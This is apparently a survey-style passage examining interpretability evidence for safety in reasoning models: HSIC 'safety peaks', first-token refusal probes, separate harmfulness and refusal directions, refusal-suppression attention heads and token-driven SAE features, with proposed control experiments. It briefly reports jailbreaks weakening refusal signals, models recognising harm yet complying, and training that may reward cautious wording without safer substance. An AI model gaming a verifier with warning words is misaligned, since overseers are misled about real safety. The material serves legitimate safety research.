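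*SafeWork-R1* does not specify whether the peaks occur in the reasoning trace or in the final answer. An example elsewhere in the paper suggests that the location could matter a great deal. A user sends a picture of a snowboarding trick in a city and asks how to improve their balance. The trace is rather loose prose that moves from the helmet in the picture to safety gear. The answer is a list of tips that includes "Safety First: Always wear protective gear" and ends with a warning to check that the area is "legally accessible". The peak words look more like the vocabulary of the answer than that of the trace. If most peaks occur in the answer, they reveal little about the reasoning.

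The word frequencies are also hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts are and how often each word occurs away from a peak. Training for efficiency should shorten responses. If "However" stays at 2% of peaks while the number of peaks falls from 500 to 300, its count drops from 10 to 6 only because there are fewer peaks. Shorter text can't explain the rise of "Avoid", so that rise is the more interesting part of the result.

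The researchers do not report scores against any other reference or compare safe responses with unsafe ones. Qian and colleagues tested the effect of suppressing thinking tokens, but these researchers describe no such test for safety words.

The scores don't support even the term "information peak." *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that mutual information is not in general a monotonic function of HSIC, so one need not rise when the other does. The proof relies on HSIC's sensitivity to scale. Shrinking one variable can give a pair with more mutual information the same HSIC as a pair with less, or a lower one. The step with the highest score in a trace may therefore not be the most informative.

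Measuring information about safety more directly is possible. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) computes the mutual information between the activation s of each SAE feature and a label y, which is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones:

MI(s, y) = Σ p(s, y) log [ p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of activation and label. The paper then gives the result a positive sign if the feature is more active on harmful responses and a negative sign if it is more active on harmless ones. Activation and label both vary across responses, so the mutual information is well defined, and the label refers to harm rather than to one particular text. But a feature that responds only to the word "avoid" could still score highly if that word is more common in harmless responses.

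### The lexical reading

On the lexical reading, the safety peaks come from learned wording, which is explanation (b). A safe answer about padlocks is likely to contain words such as "Legal" and "Avoid". The last-layer state just before the model produces "Avoid" must encode that word. If the hidden state for the reference encodes it too, the two states will resemble each other even if neither contains a judgement about harm.

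A short calculation illustrates the effect. If the researchers computed HSIC over the entries of the two vectors, as the work on mathematics probably did, the score is roughly proportional to the square of their covariance. Let w be the pattern of entries that favours "Avoid" as the next word, and split each state into this pattern and a remainder:

h_t = a·w + r  and  h_y = b·w + s

The numbers a and b are the strengths of the pattern in the model's state and in the reference. If the remainders r and s are uncorrelated with w and with each other, then

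Cov(h_t, h_y)² = a² b² Var(w)²

Doubling a, the strength of "Avoid" in the model's state, quadruples the score. Any judgement stored in the remainders adds nothing to the score in this example, so a shared word alone can produce a very high peak.

The reference state h_y could favour "Avoid" even though the reference text is complete. If h_y is the state at the last token of a page of safety advice, the model could continue with another tip or a closing reminder, so "Always", "Avoid" and "Remember" would all be likely next words. The peaks would then mark typical sentence openings, as may be the case with "So" and "Let" in mathematics. This would explain why the peak words are capitalised in the laboratory's detailed analysis, although "remember" and "avoid" are in lower case in the introduction.

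Results from Yauw and colleagues offer some indirect support. When the references for logic problems were templated sentences, the peak words included "True" and "False". Each is also the answer to some of the problems, so they fit either reading. But on multiple-choice commonsense questions, the peak words included "Option", which does not identify an answer, so its peak looks more like a match in format than information about the solution.

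Safe reasoning has a recognisable vocabulary. *RAPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason safely, counts a sentence as safe reasoning if it contains any of about twenty strings, including "illegal", "avoid", "safe" and "caution". The paper describes this as accurate enough because safe traces commonly contain at least one of them. The search matches text without measuring any judgement behind it, and strictly applied it would also flag "pharmacy", which contains "harm", and "whatever", which contains "hate". Of the peak words that the Shanghai laboratory names, only "Avoid" and "Safety" would match, ignoring capitals. "Always" and "Remember" are common in advice of every kind.

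The changes after training do not favour either reading. Safety training makes particular words more probable. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses this effect to identify what it calls safety tokens, by comparing the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version assign to each token on harmful questions and keeping the 50 tokens with the largest gaps. A word that a model writes more often has more chances to fall on a peak. If "Avoid" occurs 10 times before training and 30 times after, and half of its occurrences are peaks in both cases, its count at peaks rises from 5 to 15, but each occurrence is no more informative than before. The share of its occurrences that are peaks would be a more useful measure than the count.

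The laboratory's procedure may also have made the model's wording more similar to the references. The safety verifier that selected GPT-4o's answers also supplied rewards during training, so the model learned to write text that this verifier accepts. The researchers then compared the model's hidden states with other text that the verifier had accepted. In a sample of dialogues from a separate test, they found that SafeWork-R1 tends to add more warnings than other models. They also found that the verifier did not assign high harm scores to some answers with harmful content. They do not connect the two observations, but one possible explanation is that the verifier scores answers with warnings too favorably, in which case training would have rewarded cautious words even where the substance of the answer was no safer.

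### The case for the laboratory's reading

The lexical reading explains why a peak might occur at "Unauthorized", but not why the model chose that word. To use it in the right places, a model has to distinguish a burglar from an owner who has lost a key, or at least tell apart requests that sound like theirs. The model must make this distinction before it writes the word, and the hidden state that produces the word may well retain the result. This argument is weaker for "Remember", which fits any topic.

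The 7-billion-parameter model also scored much higher on the laboratory's safety tests. Its score rose from 50.1 to 88.3 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of risky requests with images, and from 30.8 to 84.2 on SIUO. SIUO pairs images and questions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, so reacting to alarming words in the question shouldn't be enough to do well. The model still accepted 98.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, so it had not learned to refuse everything. These results make it more plausible that the model recognises danger, but they do not show that this recognition happens at the peaks.

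*First Token Matters* provides independent support for the idea that a few words can steer a whole response. It reports that safety is very sensitive to the text inserted at the start of a trace, and that a short safety-related opening can work better than a longer one. A word such as "Avoid" could therefore have the influence that the laboratory attributes to it. But the written word could affect later text in this way whether it reflects an internal safety representation or learned wording.

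Of the three groups of words compared in *Safety Instincts* (2025), those that acknowledge a risk had the lowest entropy, meaning that models were most certain when writing them, and those that signal willingness to help had the highest. *Safety Instincts* concludes that models have internalised confident safety patterns, which fits the laboratory's account. But stock phrases would also have low entropy, because they are highly predictable. Certainty might also raise the HSIC scores directly, because a model can become more certain of its next word by producing a larger last-layer vector, and HSIC with a fixed bandwidth is sensitive to vector size.

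Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the hidden states of refusing and complying traces were at each stage of the reasoning. They used the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread within each. The ratio was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again towards the end. If safety words in the middle of a trace encoded the decision to refuse, one might expect a clearer separation there. But averaging over many traces could hide brief spikes at individual words, so this result is only weak evidence against the laboratory's claim.

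The evidence as a whole best fits explanation (c), in which a judgement and a learned vocabulary usually occur together. The peaks add little to that evidence until someone has separated the judgement from the vocabulary.

### A control with four references

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no replication or critique of the safety peaks, although there may be discussion elsewhere. The closest work, by Yauw and colleagues, covered mathematics, code, logic and commonsense questions. The experiment proposed below is original to this reference.

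The experimenter has the model answer several hundred risky questions and saves the hidden state at every step. For each question, the experimenter then prepares four references:

- **Safe:** a safe answer of the kind that the laboratory used.
- **Reworded:** the same answer without safety words. "Avoid explaining how to pick it" becomes "better leave out how to pick it".
- **Harmful:** an answer that goes along with a harmful request but contains as many safety words as the safe one, used as ordinary advice. A vague outline is enough, with no working instructions.
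- **Unrelated:** a safe answer to a different question, such as how to store bleach, with the same safety words.

All four references should have similar length and layout and end with the same punctuation mark. The experimenter scores the saved states against each reference. The model's text stays fixed, so any difference must come from the reference. Raw scores may not be comparable between references, so the experimenter measures how far the score at a safety word is above the trace's median, in units of the interquartile range (Q₃ − Q₁).

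| Explanation | Safe | Reworded | Harmful | Unrelated | Safe above harmful at the first token of the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Judgement about harm at the word | High | High | Low | High for a general judgement, low for one about this request | Not expected |
| (b) Learned wording | High | Low | High | High | No |
| (c) Both, coupled | High | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Possible |
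| (d) Judgement located elsewhere, such as before the trace | High | Low | High | High | Yes |
| Sentence position or layout | High | High | High | High | No |

Explanations (b) and (d) predict the same scores at the safety words, because (d) places the judgement somewhere else. If it is at the start of the trace, the last column distinguishes the two explanations.

The safe height minus the reworded height measures the effect of wording, since both references are safe. The safe height minus the harmful height measures the effect of safety, since both references contain safety words. If the heights were 4.0 for the safe reference, 1.5 for the reworded one and 3.8 for the harmful one, the effect of wording would be 2.5 and the effect of safety only 0.2, which favours the lexical reading. If they were 4.0, 3.7 and 1.2, the effects would be 0.3 and 2.8, which would give the laboratory's reading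 serious support.

The harmful reference is a problem because a hidden state that encodes "this is dangerous" might resemble a dangerous text more than a safe one. The prediction for explanation (a) assumes that h_y represents whether an answer is safe, and not just its topic. The experimenter should first test whether the states for safe and reworded references are closer to each other than to those for harmful ones. If they aren't, the method can't detect a safety judgement, and a low score for the reworded reference would not be evidence that the judgement is absent.

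It would also help to treat each question as one sample, pairing the state at the first safety word of the response with that question's reference. HSIC would then measure dependence across questions, as it is meant to. Swapping in the unrelated references would then be a standard permutation test, which shuffles the pairs to estimate how high the score would be by chance. To account for certainty, the experimenter could compare safety words with other words the model predicted equally confidently.

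The experimenter could also run the laboratory's original procedure on recipes, with GPT-4o's recipe as the reference. This test is easier because it needs no new references for risky questions. Explanation (b) predicts that the peaks at "Avoid" in "Avoid overmixing" and "Remember" in "Remember to rest the batter" will be as high as the peaks at those words in answers about padlocks. A signal specific to danger should be absent from the recipes.

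## Probes that predict refusal from hidden states

An HSIC score compares a hidden state with a text that the model did not write. Researchers can also train a linear probe to predict what the model will do. Ri and colleagues trained probes that accurately predicted refusal from the hidden state at the first token of the trace in all four models they tested. This suggests that the outcome may depend little on what the model writes later, including safety words, but it is harder to establish that the outcome is already fixed at that point.

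### How the probe works

The models are Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, all of which anyone can download. Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 come from WildJailbreak, where harmful requests are disguised to get past a model's safety training. The other 500 come from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written requests about weapons, terrorism and crime. Most of the 2,885 benign prompts look suspicious. For the probe, the researchers enlarged the benign set to 6,750.

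Each model wrote one trace and one answer per prompt. Four guard models, which are classifiers that judge the safety of text, then labelled only the answer. An answer counts as a refusal if at least three of them label it as one, and a tie counts as compliance. This label is coarse, since the answer in the padlock example would probably count as compliance for recommending a locksmith and bolt cutters, even though the model left out lock picking.

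The probe starts from h₀, the last-layer hidden state at the first token. Ri and colleagues scale each entry to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then reduce the vector to 100 principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. With z for these 100 values, the probe computes

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The probe fits 101 numbers on about 9,000 prompts, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, so it has little capacity to memorise individual prompts.

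To validate the probe, the researchers split the prompts into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this until every prompt has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. They compute the AUROC from these scores. For yes-or-no predictions, they choose the cutoff that maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliant answers correctly identified, without using the part under test. Plain accuracy would be misleading because Qwen3-8B complied with about nine in ten of the main prompts, so a probe that always predicted compliance would be right about 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

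### Prediction from the first token

Ri and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models and a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.88. The AUROC on all prompts together was 0.897 to 0.971, so the 0.84 to 0.95 range presumably comes from the harmful or the benign prompts alone.

As a control, a second classifier was trained on the first word of the trace. Its AUROC on all prompts was 0.499 for Qwen3-8B, 0.515 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.601 for GPT-OSS-20B. For Olmo-3-7B-Think it was 0.500 with a margin of error of zero, as one would expect if every trace opened with the same word, because a word that never changes can't predict the outcome. The control shows that the first word does not reveal the outcome, but it does not test whether the probe relies on the wording of the prompt, which also shapes the hidden state.

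If the opening word is always the same, the hidden state at the first token depends only on the prompt, and so does the probe's prediction. The result therefore means that refusal can be predicted from how the model has processed the prompt. The hidden state might show that the prompt is of a kind the model usually ends up refusing, without containing a decision to refuse it.

The probe must also give the same prediction for every trace that starts from the same prompt and opening word. If a model refuses the padlock request in six runs out of ten, even the best probe will be wrong in the other four. High scores suggest that such prompts are uncommon in these sets, but they do not show when the outcome becomes fixed in the uncertain cases. The same team's experiments with resampled traces test that more directly.

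A stronger control would be to train the same kind of classifier on the words of the prompt, with the same labels. Ri and colleagues do not report one in the paper or its appendix. If that classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with the probe's 0.95, the hidden state would add almost nothing to word counts. If it reached only 0.70, the model would have computed something about the request that word counts miss.

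*False Sense of Security* (2025) shows why this control matters. It compares probes that detect malicious prompts with naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases. Naive Bayes had accuracy close to that of the probes, ranging from 0.84 to 1.00 across combinations of datasets and mostly above 0.95. However, predicting whether a particular model will refuse a prompt is probably harder than recognising that a prompt is malicious. Ri and colleagues also chose disguised harmful requests and benign requests that look suspicious, for which vocabulary should be a less reliable guide.

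Such a control would not be hard to build. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) used one classifier to label ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 Quora questions as refusals or compliance, then trained another to predict the label from the question alone.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states reveal more than text does, though it concerns the trace rather than the prompt. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), Chan, Yong and Bach made reasoning models give an answer after each sentence of the trace. A linear probe on the hidden states predicted the safety of the final answer better than every text-based monitor they tried. Monitors such as GPT-4.1-nano scored an average of 18.9 points lower on F1, which combines precision and recall. Training may explain part of this gap, because the probe was trained on the outcomes of reasoning models and a general-purpose monitor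 may not have been.

### All prompts together or harmful prompts alone

If a model refuses harmful prompts more often than benign ones, a probe that detects only harmfulness will predict refusal better than chance across both kinds of prompt. Results on harmful prompts alone are better evidence about refusal, because the probe then has to pick up something that distinguishes the harmful requests the model refuses from those it answers.

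The refusal rates that Ri and colleagues report give a rough estimate of how well a probe could predict refusal by detecting only whether a prompt is harmful. For GPT-OSS-20B, 59% of refusals and 29% of compliant answers were responses to harmful prompts. A perfect harm detector would therefore predict refusal with an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.59 − 0.29)/2 = 0.65. The table lists this estimate for each model, based on the 2,885 main benign prompts, next to the probe's scores.

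| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | AUROC of a perfect harm detector (estimate) | AUROC of the first-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 6% | 0.60 | 0.971 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29% | 21% | 0.55 | 0.949 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 53% | 39% | 0.57 | 0.897 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 45% | 0.65 | 0.939 |

The probe does much better than a harm detector could, so harmfulness alone doesn't explain its success. This supports Ri and colleagues, and it is partly due to their choice of difficult prompts. On easier prompts, models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so a harm detector would predict refusal almost perfectly.

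Benchmarks also differ in style, so a probe could predict refusal partly by recognizing which benchmark a prompt came from. Among the harmful benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B refused 77% of the prompts in WildJailbreak and 55% in FORTRESS. Among the benign ones, it refused 58% in OR-Bench and 3% in CoCoNot. At these rates, a classifier given only the prompt's source among the five main benchmarks would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on all prompts and 0.59 on the harmful ones. Restricting the test to harmful prompts removes much, but not all, of this shortcut. Training the probe on one harmful benchmark and testing it on the other would be a stricter test.

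### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a version of the random-label check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes for grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label. "Lock" might always have label 7 and "key" label 3, whatever the sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

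selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. A simpler probe with scores of 95% and 60% would be better evidence that the hidden states represent parts of speech.

A control for a refusal probe needs random labels that follow something many prompts share, such as topic. If every prompt had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new prompts, and the control would always be at chance. An experimenter could instead toss a coin for each topic, so that all requests about locks count as "refused" and all requests about chemicals as "answered". If a probe learned these labels as well as the real ones, its success at predicting refusal might show only that topics are easy to decode.

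Ri and colleagues do not report a control task. Their probe has only 101 numbers to fit and is unlikely to succeed through memorisation, so a control based on the prompt's words would probably be more informative. Neither control can show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Where refusing and complying traces differ

For the Fisher discriminant ratio mentioned earlier, Ri and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced positions in each trace, from t = 0 to t = 99, and computed

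J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

Here μ_R(t) and μ_C(t) are the mean hidden states of refusing and complying traces at position t. The denominator is the variance within the two groups, summed over all entries of the hidden state.

J is U-shaped when plotted against t, with its lowest values in the body of the trace. Five other models showed the same shape, including one with 32 billion parameters and two trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Probes at 20 positions in the prompt predicted refusal poorly until close to the end, where they improved sharply. Ri and colleagues interpret this to mean that the outcome consolidates late in the prompt and then carries over into the trace.

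There are two reasons not to read much into the low values of J in the middle of the traces. Averaging over traces could hide brief spikes at safety words, and J also falls when hidden states vary more for reasons unrelated to refusal. Last-layer hidden states differ greatly between words, because the model uses them to choose the next word. Nearly all traces contain the same word at the first token, and they probably contain similar words at the last. Halfway through, one trace is at "bolt", another at "the" and another at a comma, and this variation could lower J there.

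If the mean of one entry of the hidden state differs by 2 between the groups, and its variance within each group is 1, then J is 4/(1 + 1) = 2. If differences between words add a variance of 9 to each group, J drops to 4/(10 + 10) = 0.2, even though the means still differ by 2. Standardising the entries, as Ri and colleagues do, does not remove this effect. The improvement late in the prompt could partly have the same cause, since many prompts end with the same punctuation mark but have little in common in the middle.

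A probe can work well even when J is low. Suppose a hidden state has 4,000 entries, each with a variance of 1 within both groups, and the group means differ in only one entry, by 6. J is 36/8,000, or 0.0045, but a probe that used this entry would separate the groups almost perfectly. Ri and colleagues give no probe results for the body of the trace, so it is unclear how well a probe could predict refusal there.

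A better test would hold the word fixed, for example by comparing the hidden states at every "avoid" in refusing and complying traces on harmful prompts. All of these states encode the word "avoid", so a consistent difference between the two groups would have to come from something else, perhaps a judgement about the request.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference in three chat models, which answer without writing a reasoning trace. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's request with the one at the last token of the template, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the user's turn. By either position, the model has processed the whole request, so both hidden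 states can contain information about all of it.

When Zhao and colleagues left out the template's closing tokens, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2.

Harmfulness and refusal usually coincide, so the informative cases are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The researchers first averaged the hidden states for two ordinary groups, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. They then scored each hidden state h from the unusual cases by which average it resembled more:

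s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If h has a cosine of 0.8 with the first average and 0.6 with the second, s is 0.2 and h belongs with the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests that models answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and the hidden states for harmless requests that they refused resembled those for other harmless requests. At the end of the template, hidden states instead resembled those for requests with the same outcome, answered or refused, though in Llama 2 this change appeared only in later layers. Hidden states therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly refusal at the end of the template.

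Alarming words alone would not explain this. The refused harmless requests come from XSTest, the test for excessive refusal, whose harmless questions often contain words such as "kill". If the signal at the end of the request merely followed such words, it should have been similar for these questions and harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction for harmfulness at the first position and a direction for refusal at the second. They tested both on harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally begin their reply with "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to an affirmative reply such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still produced "No". The harmfulness result is more informative, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal.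 Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

In a reasoning model, the trace begins just after the template, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect refusal. The first-token probe may therefore detect an early tendency to refuse as well as harmfulness. But the comparison is inexact, because a chat model begins its answer at this point, while a reasoning model writes its trace first.

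### The late fall in refusal score

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe at the end of the trace and applied it to every token of the prompt and trace. The refusal score is the probability that the probe outputs. They studied about ten reasoning models, some trained by reinforcement learning and others on the traces of a stronger model.

In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score for such requests rises gradually and stays high for most of the trace. It then drops abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed sequence that closes the trace. The drop is larger in deeper layers. Before the drop, the score is about as high as in related models with better safety training. Phi-4 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, which are safer on these tests, show little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and made the model answer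 immediately, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

They conclude that these models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention just before the answer. This conclusion depends on what the probe detects. The probe was trained to separate harmful requests that the model refused from harmless requests that it answered, so it could have learned to detect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Its accuracy of more than 95% on similar examples doesn't show which. A high score in the middle of a trace may mean only that the hidden state represents the request as harmful.

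The probe also learned only from the last position, and a direction that separates refusal from compliance there may represent something else at earlier positions. Such probes can be fragile even when the position stays the same. *Before the Last Token* reports that end-of-prompt probes trained on plain harmful and benign requests missed many jailbreaks and wrongly flagged harmless prompts on safety-related topics.

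Yin and colleagues labelled a response as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested phrase matching against human labels for responses to 50 harmful requests. Phrase matching never labelled a compliant response as a refusal, but it found only 36% of the refusals, compared with 84% for a guard model. The positive examples in Yin and colleagues' data are therefore likely to be refusals with stock openings, and a probe at the last position may partly detect that the next word is "I'm" or "Sorry".

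### The attention heads behind the fall

Yin and colleagues then looked for the components that lower the score. A transformer's attention step consists of many heads, units that each copy information from earlier positions and add a vector to the hidden state. The researchers took the vector Δh that a single head adds at the position of the drop, set the other heads in its layer to zero and applied the probe:

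score of the head = w·Δh + b

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to an entry with a weight of −4 and nothing elsewhere, it lowers the score by 2. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score strongly, and Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads. The calculation includes only a head's direct contribution, not what later layers do with that contribution.

To test whether these heads affect behaviour, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, as expected, since they had selected heads that lowered it. More importantly, removing 3% reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%. In their later training experiments, two DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of prompts before any change.

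This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the intervention changed what the models wrote. However, Yin and colleagues do not describe comparing the results with randomly chosen heads or testing whether the altered models still answer harmless requests. A model that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also give few harmful answers. The researchers do warn that removing many heads can make the text collapse and may damage other abilities, and that the rest of the network can compensate for missing parts.

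They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, reduced harmful answers on one benchmark from 32% to 5% for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 31% to 3% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on the full set reduced them to 2.5% and 1%. They describe no baseline trained on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is hard to tell how much choosing examples by the size of the drop helped.

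### Comparing the fall with the U-shaped curve

The two studies measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Yin and colleagues' refusal score is the output of one fixed probe, averaged over harmful requests. This refusal signal is strong throughout the body of the trace and disappears at the end. Ri and colleagues' J compares refusing and complying traces at each position, and finds that they differ least in the body and more at the end.

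Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests. Midway through the trace, the refusal score is 0.80 for traces that end in refusal and 0.75 for traces that end in compliance. By the end, it is still 0.80 for the refusing traces but has dropped to 0.20 for the complying ones. The average score falls from 0.76 to 0.32, which matches the drop that Yin and colleagues describe. The gap between the groups grows from 0.05 to 0.60, which would help to raise J, so the same hidden states can produce both a lower average score and a higher J.

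The DeepSeek version of Llama-8B appears in both studies and shows both patterns. But J also rises at the end in Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-8B, which come from model families where Yin and colleagues saw little or no drop. In those models, the groups may separate because refusing traces' scores rise, or J may rise only because the traces end in similar words.

It is harder to explain why complying traces have high refusal scores for most of their length if hidden states already differ by outcome at the first token. In the body of the trace, the probe used by Yin and colleagues may mainly detect harmfulness, which refusing and complying traces on harmful requests share. The first-token probe was trained on a wider mix of cases, including harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused, so it could detect a tendency to refuse that the other probe misses.

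Those mismatched cases would also test whether the high score in the body represents harmfulness. If it does, the score should be low for harmless requests that the model goes on to refuse and high for harmful requests that it goes on to answer. Safety words in traces where the model complies could then reflect a real recognition of harm that has little effect on the answer.

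## Tests for signals driven by words alone

A high refusal score in the body of a trace could mean that the model recognizes harm, or it could reflect only the words that usually accompany such recognition. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary the wording and the meaning independently. Ma and colleagues did this on a large scale. They studied SAE features that supposedly encode reasoning, not safety, but much of their method also applies to safety signals.

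### Three criteria for a genuine feature

To find reasoning features, researchers often run a model on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, then pick out the features that are much more active on the traces. But traces also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects only those words would stand out just as clearly. Ma and colleagues therefore require a genuine feature to meet three criteria: reasoning specificity, non-spurious correlation (it does not activate on stock phrases such as "therefore" in other text) and semantic invariance (it still activates when the reasoning is paraphrased). The first three conditions for genuine encoding given earlier adapt these criteria to safety.

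A feature that detects "wait" may meet the criterion of reasoning specificity, but it fails the other two. Amplifying it could still change behaviour, because the model would write "wait" more often, and the written word might lead the model to check its work. Ma and colleagues therefore do not accept successful steering as proof that a feature represents reasoning.

### Why sparse coding favours a stable cue

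Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. They model the hidden state during reasoning as the sum of a stable cue and a part that varies with the phrasing and the order of the steps:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The vector v₁ is the direction of the cue, and a is its strength. The vector g is random, with its variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and an expected squared length of 1. An SAE describes h with a list of strengths z that minimises

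‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, where the columns of W are the k directions. The second is a penalty on the sum of the absolute strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Since the directions are perpendicular, the best solution treats each one separately. It moves every strength towards zero by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. The cue therefore survives with strength max(a − λ/2, 0), however large k is. For the varied part, the theorem gives an upper limit on the expected squared length that remains:

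E‖z₂,…,z_k‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u,  where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the strength of the cue falls only from 1 to 0.9. At most 48% of the varied part's squared length remains if it covers 100 directions, 5.4% if it covers 400, and 0.3% if it covers 900. The varied part has the same total size in each case, but it is spread over more directions, so each strength is smaller. With 400 directions, a typical strength is 0.05, half the cutoff of 0.1, so the SAE discards nearly all of them.

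Many SAEs instead keep only the K largest strengths. For these SAEs, a second theorem limits the expected surviving share of the varied part to K/(k − 1) × (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2). If K is 5 and there are 1,000 directions, the limit is about 9%.

Ma and colleagues present the theoretical model as motivation, since it describes an ideal SAE with a perfect dictionary and ignores how training finds one. It also doesn't distinguish words from judgements, because sparse coding keeps whatever is stable and the theorem only assumes that the stable part is a cue. If a language model represented "this request is dangerous" as one direction with similar strength across many phrasings, an SAE would keep it as readily as it keeps "wait". Research on refusal directions suggests that some safety-related information has this form, so the theorem may be a weaker reason to doubt safety features than reasoning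 features.

### Selecting candidates

For reasoning text, Ma and colleagues used traces on difficult mathematics problems from a collection called s1K, and traces on general questions. For comparison, they used ordinary text from the Pile, a large and varied collection that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. They drew 1,000 texts from each source and cut them to 64 tokens. For each text, they recorded a feature's highest activation at any token and then computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two means in units of the pooled standard deviation:

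d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s_pooled

If a feature averages 12 on reasoning text and 8 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5 in both, Cohen's d is 0.8, which is a large effect by convention. The candidates were the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments.

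This contrast is loose because mathematical traces differ from most of the Pile in topic as well as in reasoning, so some candidates may respond to mathematics. A feature that tracked reasoning in general should be a candidate for both mathematics and general questions, but in the Gemma-3 models, the two lists of 100 candidates at a given layer shared only 11 to 32 features.

### Token injection

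Ma and colleagues tested whether words alone could activate a feature. They ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them, then inserted three of the top ten into a 64-token passage of ordinary text from the Pile.

Suppose a feature responds most strongly to "wait", "but" and "let". The test adds these words to the start of a passage, so "The museum opens at nine" becomes "wait but let The museum opens at nine". The passage still contains no reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning should remain inactive. If the feature's average activation rises from 20 to 44 across many passages, with a standard deviation of 30, the effect size d is 0.8 and the feature counts as token-driven.

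The researchers also scattered the tokens through the text, replaced existing words with them, or inserted two-word and three-word sequences, making eight methods in all. For each feature, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by the method with the largest effect. A d of at least 0.8 counts as a large effect, at least 0.5 as medium, and at least 0.2 as weak. Features with a d below 0.2, or without a statistically significant effect, count as context-dependent. Picking the largest of eight effects inflates d slightly, but chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2, which is about three standard errors from zero with samples of this size.

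The table lists the share of candidates that responded to insertion. The ranges cover three layers.

| Model | Any effect, mathematics | Any effect, general questions | Medium or large, mathematics | Medium or large, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 45–79% | 56–83% | 29–64% | 41–58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 89–90% | 72–79% | 71–75% | 54–61% |
| DeepSeek version of Llama-8B | 77% | 59% | 58% | 39% |
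| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 67% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 43% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56% | 43% | 20% | 8% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates showed an effect, a range that covers the first three models and includes weak effects. At an effect size (d) of 0.2, an altered passage scores higher than an untouched one about 56% of the time, and at 0.8 about 71% of the time. Across the first three models, 74% of candidates showed some effect and 56% showed a medium or large one. The lexical explanation therefore accounts for many candidates, but in the Gemma-2 models most effects were weak or absent.

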